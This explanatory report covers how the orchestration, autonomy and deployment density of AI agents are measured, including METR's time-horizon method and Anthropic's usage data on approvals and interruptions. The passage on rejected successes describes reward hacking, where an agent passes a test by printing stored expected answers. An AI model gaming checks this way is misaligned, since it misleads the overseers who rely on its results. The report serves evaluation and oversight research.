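# Measuring growth in the orchestration, autonomy and deployment density of commercial AI systems

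## What orchestration, autonomy and deployment density mean

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal, for example by running code or sending messages. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent given one instruction can search a company's files, change some of them, check the result and try again. Companies sell agents for writing software, answering customers and doing research, and one buyer may run many at once.

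Orchestration means splitting a task into steps and coordinating the models, tools and agents that carry them out. Autonomy in use is how much an agent does in real work without human approval, correction or input. Deployment density is the number of agents running at the same time, in total or per worker, company or user.

Forecasters want to track all three over time because tests of AI models show only what a model could do if allowed. How fast AI changes employment, electricity demand or the pace of research depends on how much work people actually give it. Safety researchers worry more specifically about human attention, since someone who can check every action of one agent cannot do the same for thirty. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, notes that approving each action becomes less practical as the number of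 steps grows. Oversight then depends on whether a person can still see what is happening and step in, which no test before release can show.

### One agent's loop

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, gives the example of a programmer typing "fix the failing tests". (Tests are short programs that check whether the main program does what it should.) The agent might then run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again.

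The underlying mechanism is simple. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's rival product. The software around the model puts the user's instruction into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a closing message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running the tests. If the output is a tool call, the software carries out the action, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. In the example, the first result is a list of errors, and the next output is a request to search for the files behind them. The loop repeats until the model produces a closing message.

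Bolin calls everything from the user's input to that closing message one turn. A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Each result makes the prompt longer, and a model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once (a token is the unit of text AI models read and write, about three quarters of an English word). Codex therefore replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length. How long an agent can keep going thus depends partly on how the product manages the history, and a better product can lengthen turns with no change in the model.

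### The same job with subagents

Suppose the tests fail in three unrelated parts of the program. One agent could repair them in sequence. If it has a tool for starting other agents, it can instead act as a lead agent. It runs the tests, sorts the errors into three groups and starts three subagents, each with a written assignment. Each subagent reads, edits and tests in its own loop, then returns a short summary. The lead agent collects the summaries, runs the full set of tests and writes the closing message. The programmer types the same four words and gets the same repaired program as with a single agent.

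*How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that, in Anthropic's research feature, each subagent's assignment needs to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries, or several subagents will do the same search. Anthropic also wrote rules into the lead agent's instructions for how many agents and tool calls to use. A simple factual question gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison gets 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may get more than 10 subagents.

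*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in symbols. At each step, the orchestrator observes the state of the work and selects an action. To start a subagent, it must specify a role, an underlying model, a set of tools, and the local context or instructions. *Hₜ* is the set of agents running at step *t*, and the system's parallelism is the size of that set, *ρₜ = |Hₜ|*. Averaging this over a whole run gives the "parallelism rate", which counts only subagents. The repair job therefore counts as three agents, or four if the lead agent is included while it waits.

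Either a lead agent or a script can hold the plan. In Claude Code, the model can decide turn by turn which subagents to start, or it can write a script that starts them, holds the intermediate results and returns only the final answer. Anthropic describes the difference as one of who holds the plan. An older Anthropic guide, *Building effective agents*, reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and uses "workflow" for those in which code written in advance directs them. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) helps with both cases by separating who carries out each activity from who orchestrates the process. Either role can be filled by a human, a set of rules or an agent. For example, a detective who sends digital evidence to an AI agent for analysis is still orchestrating the investigation.

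### How the three quantities come apart

Orchestration has no natural unit. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) treats it as a network, defined by which agents are linked and how information flows between them. People can't plot a network on a trend line, so in practice they count tool calls or agents per task. Both are imperfect proxies for orchestration, since a badly organised job can score high on either.

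The repair job shows how orchestration can grow while autonomy and deployment density stay the same. Suppose four programmers at a company each have one agent working on such a job, and each programmer approves every edit. The company then replaces those four jobs with a single job on which a lead agent and three subagents work at once. Deployment density hasn't changed, because the company still has four agents running, and autonomy hasn't changed, because every edit still needs approval.

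Changing one setting can give the original single agent more autonomy on the same six-step task. In Claude Code's manual mode, the programmer must approve file edits and commands, so this job needs at least three approvals, two for test runs and one for the edit. In auto mode, according to Anthropic, a separate classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones, so the programmer may not have to approve anything.

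Deployment density increases if forty programmers run the original job at the same time, each using one agent and approving every edit. Ten times as many agents are then running, but no job is more complex or more independent.

### Why a long run is not the same as autonomy

An agent's working time is easy to measure because software logs it automatically, but it can change when the agent's autonomy does not. If the tests in the example take forty minutes to run instead of four, the agent works much longer with the same freedom. A faster model shortens the run without reducing that freedom. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for these reasons, and notes that subagents also shorten turns because more of the work happens at once.

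Autonomy is better judged by what a person hands over. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, another Claude Code guide, lists four things a user can hand over in turn: the check on the work, the condition for stopping, the trigger that starts the job, and finally the prompt itself. An agent that wakes every hour, looks for new bug reports and fixes them in five minutes with nobody watching has more autonomy than one that runs all afternoon beside a programmer who approves each change. Some researchers sort such arrangements into formal levels. Running without people present is not enough to make a system autonomous. Ordinary scripts have run overnight for decades, and Dumas and colleagues call them automated because somebody fixed every decision in advance. They keep "autonomous" for systems in which agents manage the process themselves.

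Even a turn can be defined in more than one way. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on usage data from Claude Code, defines a turn as a run of consecutive interactions bounded by human input. Taken literally, this definition ends the turn when a user types a correction while the agent is working. In Claude Code's own usage, however, the agent picks up the correction within the same turn, so two analysts could get different turn lengths from the same log.

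### Capability and use

Capability is what a system can do in a test, whereas use is what people let it do. The best-known measure of capability for agents is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length here means the time a human expert needs. Turn length, approval rates and the number of running agents are measures of use.

Anthropic treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the product's design. The same model can have very little autonomy at a bank and a great deal on a hobbyist's laptop. A rise in autonomy therefore does not by itself show that models have improved, since users may have grown more trusting or a company may have changed a default setting.

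A deployment overhang is the gap that exists when models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The idea is useful but hard to quantify. Time horizon is measured in hours of human work and turn length in hours of elapsed time, so the difference between them is not meaningful. Turns may also be short because people have many short jobs to do, in which case turn length is weak evidence of how much they trust the models.

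### An identity that links them

One piece of arithmetic ties most of this together:

**agent-hours per day = tasks started per day × average agents per task × average hours each agent runs**

Suppose a hypothetical company starts 200 tasks a day, uses an average of 3 agents per task, and runs each agent for half an hour. That makes 200 × 3 × 0.5 = 300 agent-hours a day, or an average of 300 / 24 = 12.5 agents running at once. If all the work falls within an eight-hour office day, the average during those hours is 37.5. If the company has 500 employees, the round-the-clock average is 2.5 running agents per 100 workers.

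The identity holds exactly only if the last average is taken over agents, not tasks. Suppose one task uses a single agent for four hours and another uses nine agents for one hour each. The true total is 13 agent-hours, from ten agents that average 1.3 hours. Averaging within each task first, then across the two tasks, gives 2.5 hours per agent and a total of 25, nearly double the true figure. Waiting time also has to be treated consistently, so if an agent waits an hour for someone to approve an edit, the same rule must decide whether that hour counts as running time in every case.

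Orchestration appears in the identity as agents per task, and density is the left-hand side divided by 24. Autonomy does not appear, because hours of running do not measure it. Changes in the factors can also offset one another. If three subagents split a one-hour job into twenty minutes each, agents per task triple, hours per agent fall by two thirds, and agent-hours stay the same (leaving aside the lead agent's time).

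### Stocks and flows

Published counts of agents often fail to distinguish stocks from flows. A stock is the number of things that exist at a given moment, such as agents registered with a company's software. A flow is the number of events over a period, such as tasks started per day.

Factory robots are a clearer precedent for measuring density. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* defines robot density as the number of operational industrial robots relative to the number of employees. China has about 2 million of these robots, by far the largest total in the world, and its flow of new installations was 295,000 in 2024. But because its workforce is so large, its density is only 166 per 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 1,220 in South Korea. The leading country can therefore depend on whether total, flow or density is measured.

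The analogy is weaker for software. A factory robot is a costly machine that somebody presumably bought to use, whereas registering an agent can cost next to nothing. A company with a thousand registered agents and no tasks has a deployment density of zero. Microsoft advises businesses to find the right "human-agent ratio", but that ratio depends heavily on which agents are counted. Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, publishes a stock measure, the average number of agents activated per organisation. It also publishes a flow measure that it devised, the Agentic Work Unit, which is one discrete task completed by an agent. The flow measure is closer to actual work, but neither gives the number of agents running at once, which also depends on how long each agent runs.

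The number of agents a firm reports also depends on how it defines an agent. In Claude Code, a user can run a command in the background while the conversation continues. Anthropic specifies that this does not start an agent, although a "forked" copy of the conversation does count as a subagent. A firm that counted every background process as an agent would report more agents for the same work.

### Doubling times, and where measurement stops

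Growth in this field is usually quick enough that people quote it as a doubling time, meaning how long a quantity growing at a constant percentage rate takes to double. If a quantity goes from *x₁* to *x₂* over a period Δ*t*, the doubling time is

***T* = Δ*t* × ln 2 / ln(*x₂*/*x₁*)**

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the invented company goes from 300 agent-hours a day to 1,080 in twelve months. The ratio is 3.6, so *T* = 12 × 0.693 / 1.281, or about 6.5 months. The parts of the identity might look like this:

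| Invented figures | Start | A year later | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks started per day | 200 | 300 | ×1.5 | 20.5 months |
| Average agents per task | 3 | 6 | ×2 | 12 months |
| Average hours each agent runs | 0.5 | 0.6 | ×1.2 | 45.6 months |
| Agent-hours per day | 300 | 1,080 | ×3.6 | 6.5 months |

The total doubles in six and a half months, even though none of its parts doubles in less than a year, because the total is the product of those parts. A headline about explosive growth in agent-hours is therefore compatible with fairly ordinary growth in each part, and nothing in the company needs to have sped up.

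The formula uses only two data points, so it gives the same 6.5 months whether the company grew steadily all year or did nothing for eleven months and then bought a new product. It therefore cannot show a change of pace, which people loosely call an inflection point (strictly, the place where a curve stops bending one way and starts bending the other).

It is also the usual way to get from a measurement to a forecast. The 1,080 agent-hours are a measurement, recorded in the imaginary company's log. The 3,888 agent-hours that another year of the same growth would produce are a forecast. That forecast rests on the log and on the assumption that tasks, agents per task and hours will all keep growing as they did, for which the log contains no evidence.

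## How long a task AI can complete: the time-horizon measure

METR, a research nonprofit, developed the time-horizon measure. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR wanted a scale that would outlast any single test. Models soon reach the top score on an ordinary benchmark, and scores on the harder benchmark that replaces it can't be compared with the old ones. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take people, which puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale.

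### From timed engineers to one number

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks. The shortest are 66 single-step questions that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 are software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. One, rated at 56 minutes, is to work out from examples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a program to do the conversion. The last seven are machine learning research projects, each with a fixed rating of eight hours.

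METR then timed people on most of the tasks. It contracted professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and collected more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three engineers finish a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes and a fourth gives up, the task's length is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, which is 60 minutes.

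Next, the model attempts each task several times (eight in the original study, six in METR's current procedure). It works inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. A program scores each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass mark at roughly what a competent person achieves.

The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the model's results:

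***p* = *σ*(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))**

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve gives the values of *h* and *β* that best match the results. *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, because when *t* equals *h* the expression in brackets is zero and *σ*(0) is one half.

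Take an invented agent for which the fit gives *h* = 120 minutes and *β* = 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. A 30-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so its success probability is *σ*(0.6 × 2), or 77%. The rest of the curve looks like this:

| Human time | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. *σ*(*x*) equals 0.8 when *x* is 1.386, so log₂(120/*t*) is 1.386/0.6 = 2.31, and *t* is about 24 minutes. That is about a fifth of the agent's two-hour horizon at 50% reliability. The gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

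Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a more general definition. If *p*(*t*) is the average success rate on tasks of length *t*, the *q*-time horizon is *p*⁻¹(*q*), the task length at which that rate falls to *q*. They also point out that the fit doesn't use release dates. The exponential growth that appears when METR plots horizons against release dates is therefore a finding rather than an assumption of the statistical model.

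The time horizon is an average, and an agent's success can vary a good deal among tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were which could rely on the agent for some two-hour tasks and avoid giving it others.

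### Difficulty, not running time

The hours in a time horizon describe how difficult a task is for a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its estimates, says explicitly that a two-hour horizon does not mean the agent can work alone for two hours, though people often read it that way. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. An agent with a five-minute horizon could also run for a whole weekend if it kept repeating the same failed command.

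METR also excludes work that people could easily split up. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. A company that starts a thousand subagents on a thousand small jobs greatly raises its deployment density without changing its model's time horizon.

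A time horizon also depends on which people are timed. METR's contractors start each task without prior context, as a new hire would. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The models performed as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A two-hour horizon therefore means about two hours of work for a capable person new to the project, which could be under half an hour for someone who maintains the code.

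### The task suites and their ceiling

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31, and used estimates for the others. Across the whole suite, Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks with expert-estimated times at 29%, so estimates are most common among the long tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

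Changing the tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Most of the new estimates still lay within the old confidence intervals, but only because those intervals were so wide.

The enlarged suite was hard enough to measure new models well for only a few months. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned against taking the figure literally. By Cotra's count, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To locate the point where success falls to 50%,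 METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. With few such tasks, the data can still rule out a low horizon but can hardly rule out a very high one, so the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Several prominent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had no published horizon at that point. METR attributes this to limited capacity and cautions readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models.

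*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked why an organisation with METR's money hadn't made more tasks of 16 hours to five days. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less and that METR had to build much longer ones. Cost is probably part of the difficulty. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task, so a five-day task would take twenty working days of expert labour, and more if some attempts failed.

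### Levels in late 2026

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), introduced the longer tasks on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) gives the main results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, crediting the news site The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon of the leading models is doubling about every 3.6 months. The human completion times in the new suite are again mostly estimates.

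| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | METR |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
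| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | — | Faisal |

The first five rows are METR's January 2026 estimates, which may be slightly off because METR corrected an error in its curve fitting that March. The last row deserves less weight because it comes from a different suite and a press report. It is still consistent with the row above it, since twelve hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach about forty hours in August.

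A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth a year. Kwa and colleagues originally reported a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019, or a little over threefold growth a year. Faisal gives the original chart's rate as "roughly every four months", but that is closer to METR's January estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023. Whether these figures reflect a real change of pace depends partly on which models and tasks each one covers.

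Forecasters have found time horizons hard to predict even a few months ahead. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the leading time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, the length of a working week.

### How far off the levels could be

METR's published intervals treat each task's human time as exactly known, although it may come from three attempts or from a guess. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals for individual models widened by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be 17 hours or 92 hours.

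Leaving out failed human attempts also introduces a bias. If half the engineers give up on a task, the average time of those who finished makes it look easier than it was. Counting the failures raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. METR thinks its contractors probably took longer than professionals would in an ordinary job, because they lacked the context those professionals have. The two biases push in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether they cancel out.

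The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in estimated task length than the horizons themselves. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every model's horizon without changing the slope. Kwa and colleagues make the same argument for trusting the trend over any single point. However, no one has tested whether METR gave its harder tasks to its better engineers. If it did, the long tasks would look too short, and growth would be faster than the chart shows.

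Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the chart are equally hard. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without that assumption, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their model predicted results left out of the fit better than a standard logistic model did. Their finding affects how to interpret progress in 2023 and 2024 more than in 2026, because difficulty seems to rise fairly evenly above half an hour, though there are few long tasks to test this.

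The choice of scaffold matters less than critics feared, at least on the older tasks. When METR moved to new testing software in January, its estimate on those tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and fell from 94 to 78 minutes for o3. Both shifts are well inside the confidence intervals. METR's page also lists Claude Code and Codex, the products that programmers use, among the scaffolds it chooses from, although the LessWrong post complained that METR doesn't test models inside them.

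### Successes that reviewers reject

A model can pass a test without doing the work. For instance, an agent told to speed up a program might store the expected answers and print them. Researchers call this reward hacking, and an automatic scorer will often record it as a success. METR looks for suspect runs using language models, keyword searches and reading by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and change the score where they think it necessary. METR also fixed or dropped tasks that were easy to cheat on in its January revision.

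The published horizon therefore depends partly on human rulings about what counts as cheating. A few debatable rulings could noticeably change the estimate for a leading model when there are only 19 long tasks, though they would hardly matter in a suite with hundreds of short ones.

### Clean tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, with success criteria that software can check. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But success rates improved about as quickly on the messier half as on the cleaner half, and METR uses this result to defend the trend.

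METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate every job, including that jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, though the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It also found that agents did substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole rather than by an automatic test.

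Newer evidence from inside companies suggests that the drop is large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data that OpenAI and Google had published on tasks from their own staff. According to Faisal's account of the analysis, the real-work horizon at 80% reliability was about 9 minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam found that extrapolating METR's chart for the same models gave horizons 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

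That comparison probably overstates METR's error. The higher figures are Naam's estimates, not METR measurements, and they convert each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a time horizon. The two sides may also measure task length differently. If the companies' task lengths reflect how long their own experienced staff would need, METR's finding that contractors take 5 to 18 times longer would account for much of a 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of roughly 2 to 7. Naam's addendum also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Even so, the remaining gap would make the chart's time horizons several times too long as a guide to ordinary work.

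Another result points the same way and does not depend on converting hours. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, tried six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November update also included tasks with no automatic check. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. Accounts of the result seem contradictory. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the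 bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Faisal's article states in a summary line that no model cleared the bar, but then gives the same borderline rating for Opus 5.5.

Both accounts are second-hand, but their findings are compatible. The best designs apparently came close to METR's minimum standard, but METR's researchers still wouldn't have used any of them. That would be a clear improvement within a year, since models had recently been nowhere near good enough at this task.

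Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments and, in a separate test, at judging research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Because the answer key consists of human preferences, the test can't show whether a model that disagreed was wrong or had noticed something the researchers missed.

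Nobody has yet converted results like these into a time horizon in hours. METR's update includes few judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. METR already draws on a wider range of evidence when it assesses a new model. For its September 2026 review of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It ran only a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task called Sunlight that ends in a written report. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary.

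## How much independence users give AI agents

A model's time horizon doesn't measure whether a programmer using it approves every edit or lets it run unattended. The most detailed public evidence on that comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of millions of interactions with its models. Other researchers have published usage data from other sources and a survey of people who build agents.

These sources rely on five kinds of measure, each with its own blind spot:

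| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Turn length | Time from when the agent starts work to when it stops | Idle waiting, and the speed of the model |
| Approvals | Whether a person clears actions before the agent takes them | People who approve without reading |
| Interruptions | How often a person stops the agent mid-turn | Close watching that never leads to an interruption |
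| Agent-initiated stops | How often the agent stops to ask something | Questions the agent should have asked but didn't |
| Graded levels | A rating of the whole arrangement on a scale | Changes too small to move the rating |

### Studying transcripts that nobody reads

Anthropic used data from Claude Code and from its public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The API data covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same job, so it analysed that traffic one tool call at a time.

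To protect privacy, researchers used a tool to analyze the conversations instead of reading them. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) identifies the tool as Clio. For the API data, Claude read each sampled tool call with the instructions and conversation around it. It rated the action's risk and the agent's independence, each from 1 to 10, and judged whether a human was involved. Anthropic grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the ratings. The system automatically dropped clusters with too few tool calls or customers.

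Dropping small clusters protects individual customers, but it also removes uses that only a few of them have tried, which may include some of the most independent agents. Claude's labels are also hard to check. Anthropic validated them against internal data where it could, and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but sometimes reported a human who wasn't there. An agent that moderates users' messages can mislead it, for example, because the transcript contains human writing even though no human is directing the agent.

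### A stable median and a moving tail

Half of all Claude Code turns last less than about 45 seconds. Over the months Anthropic studied, that median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

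Taking the rise as 25 to 45 minutes in 100 days, the doubling time is

***T* = 100 × ln 2 / ln(45/25) = 100 × 0.693 / 0.588 ≈ 118 days**

There are good reasons not to extrapolate from that rate, which would put the longest turns past five hours by December 2026. The figure slipped after mid-January, and elsewhere in the study Anthropic gives it as about 42 minutes. If that was the level in mid-February, applying the same formula to the whole period of about 140 days gives a doubling time of 187 days, more than 50% longer than the estimate without the last six weeks of data.

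Anthropic suggests two causes for the decline. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Holiday hobby projects may also have made the early January peak unusually high. Latent Space's *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study*, a commentary on the results, describes a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Because the series moves this much with holidays, changes in the user base and model releases, estimating a growth rate requires far more than 100 days of data.

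### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

At the time of the study, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

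People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance and so have little reason to step in later, whereas experienced users let the agent work and redirect it when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but interruptions also have other causes. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, only about half clearly involved a user catching a problem. In 32% the user supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had already received enough help, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally.

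Growing trust might also explain less of the rise in auto-approval than it appears to. The chart covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been willing to delegate from the start, while more cautious people may have used the product less or stopped using it. Comparing new users with experienced ones can't distinguish this selection effect from growing trust. Anthropic also acknowledges that some users may just have been slow to change a default setting.

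Counting approvals will probably become less informative over time. In Claude Code's newer auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions, so a session can be checked without any human approvals. Human approval can also be a weak check when there is too much to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

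### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that Claude can recognise its own uncertainty to some extent, but warns that it may ask at the wrong moments and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks.

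Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to request passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. Some of these stops don't depend on how certain the agent is about the task, since an agent that lacks a password has to stop either way.

Every question ends a turn, so turn length depends partly on how often the model asks them. If a developer trained its next model to ask more questions, turns would get shorter even if users trusted it just as much. A model that asked too few questions would have longer turns and so look more autonomous by this measure.

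### Tool calls with a human involved

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API. Claude classified 73% as having some human involvement and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering.

Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Autonomy and risk were only loosely related. Routine checks that a system was still running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 and 2.2, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

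Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected a human who wasn't there. But the true share could be higher than estimated if a customer's staff review an agent's work later in a system Anthropic can't see.

The 73% is a reasonable description of agent activity, but the share of agents that people supervise could be quite different. If 100 supervised agents make 10 tool calls each and one unattended agent makes 1,000, half of all tool calls have no human involved, although 99% of the agents are supervised. Anthropic notes that its sample overrepresents jobs with many tool calls.

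### How new users can hide a change

When a product's user base doubles in weeks, its averages can move in the opposite direction to its users' behaviour. Suppose 80% of users are experienced and auto-approve 40% of their sessions, while 20% are new and auto-approve 20%. If everyone runs the same number of sessions, the average is

**0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%**

New customers then sign up until the two groups are equal in size. Over the same period both groups become more trusting, and their rates rise to 42% and 22%:

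**0.5 × 42% + 0.5 × 22% = 32%**

The average falls by four points even though both groups now delegate more. Higher rates within the groups add two points, but the larger share of beginners subtracts six. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

One remedy is to hold the mix of users at its starting proportions. That gives 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 22% = 38%, which correctly shows a two-point rise. Another remedy is to follow people who joined in the same month. Without such a correction, the distortion reverses when sign-ups slow. If the experienced group returned to 80% of users without anyone changing their habits further, the average would climb from 32% to 38%, and a chart of it would wrongly suggest a surge in trust.

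Changes in the mix of users can also shift percentiles. If newcomers run as many turns as existing users, but none of the very long ones, the new 99.9th percentile equals the old 99.8th. The figure drops even though the existing users haven't changed. Something like this could explain the decline in early 2026.

Anthropic uses the same reasoning to explain the stable median, since beginners grant less freedom and a growing product has many of them. But the median would also be stable if typical users had not changed their habits. The published percentiles are not broken down by when users joined, so they can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

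### Who makes the decisions

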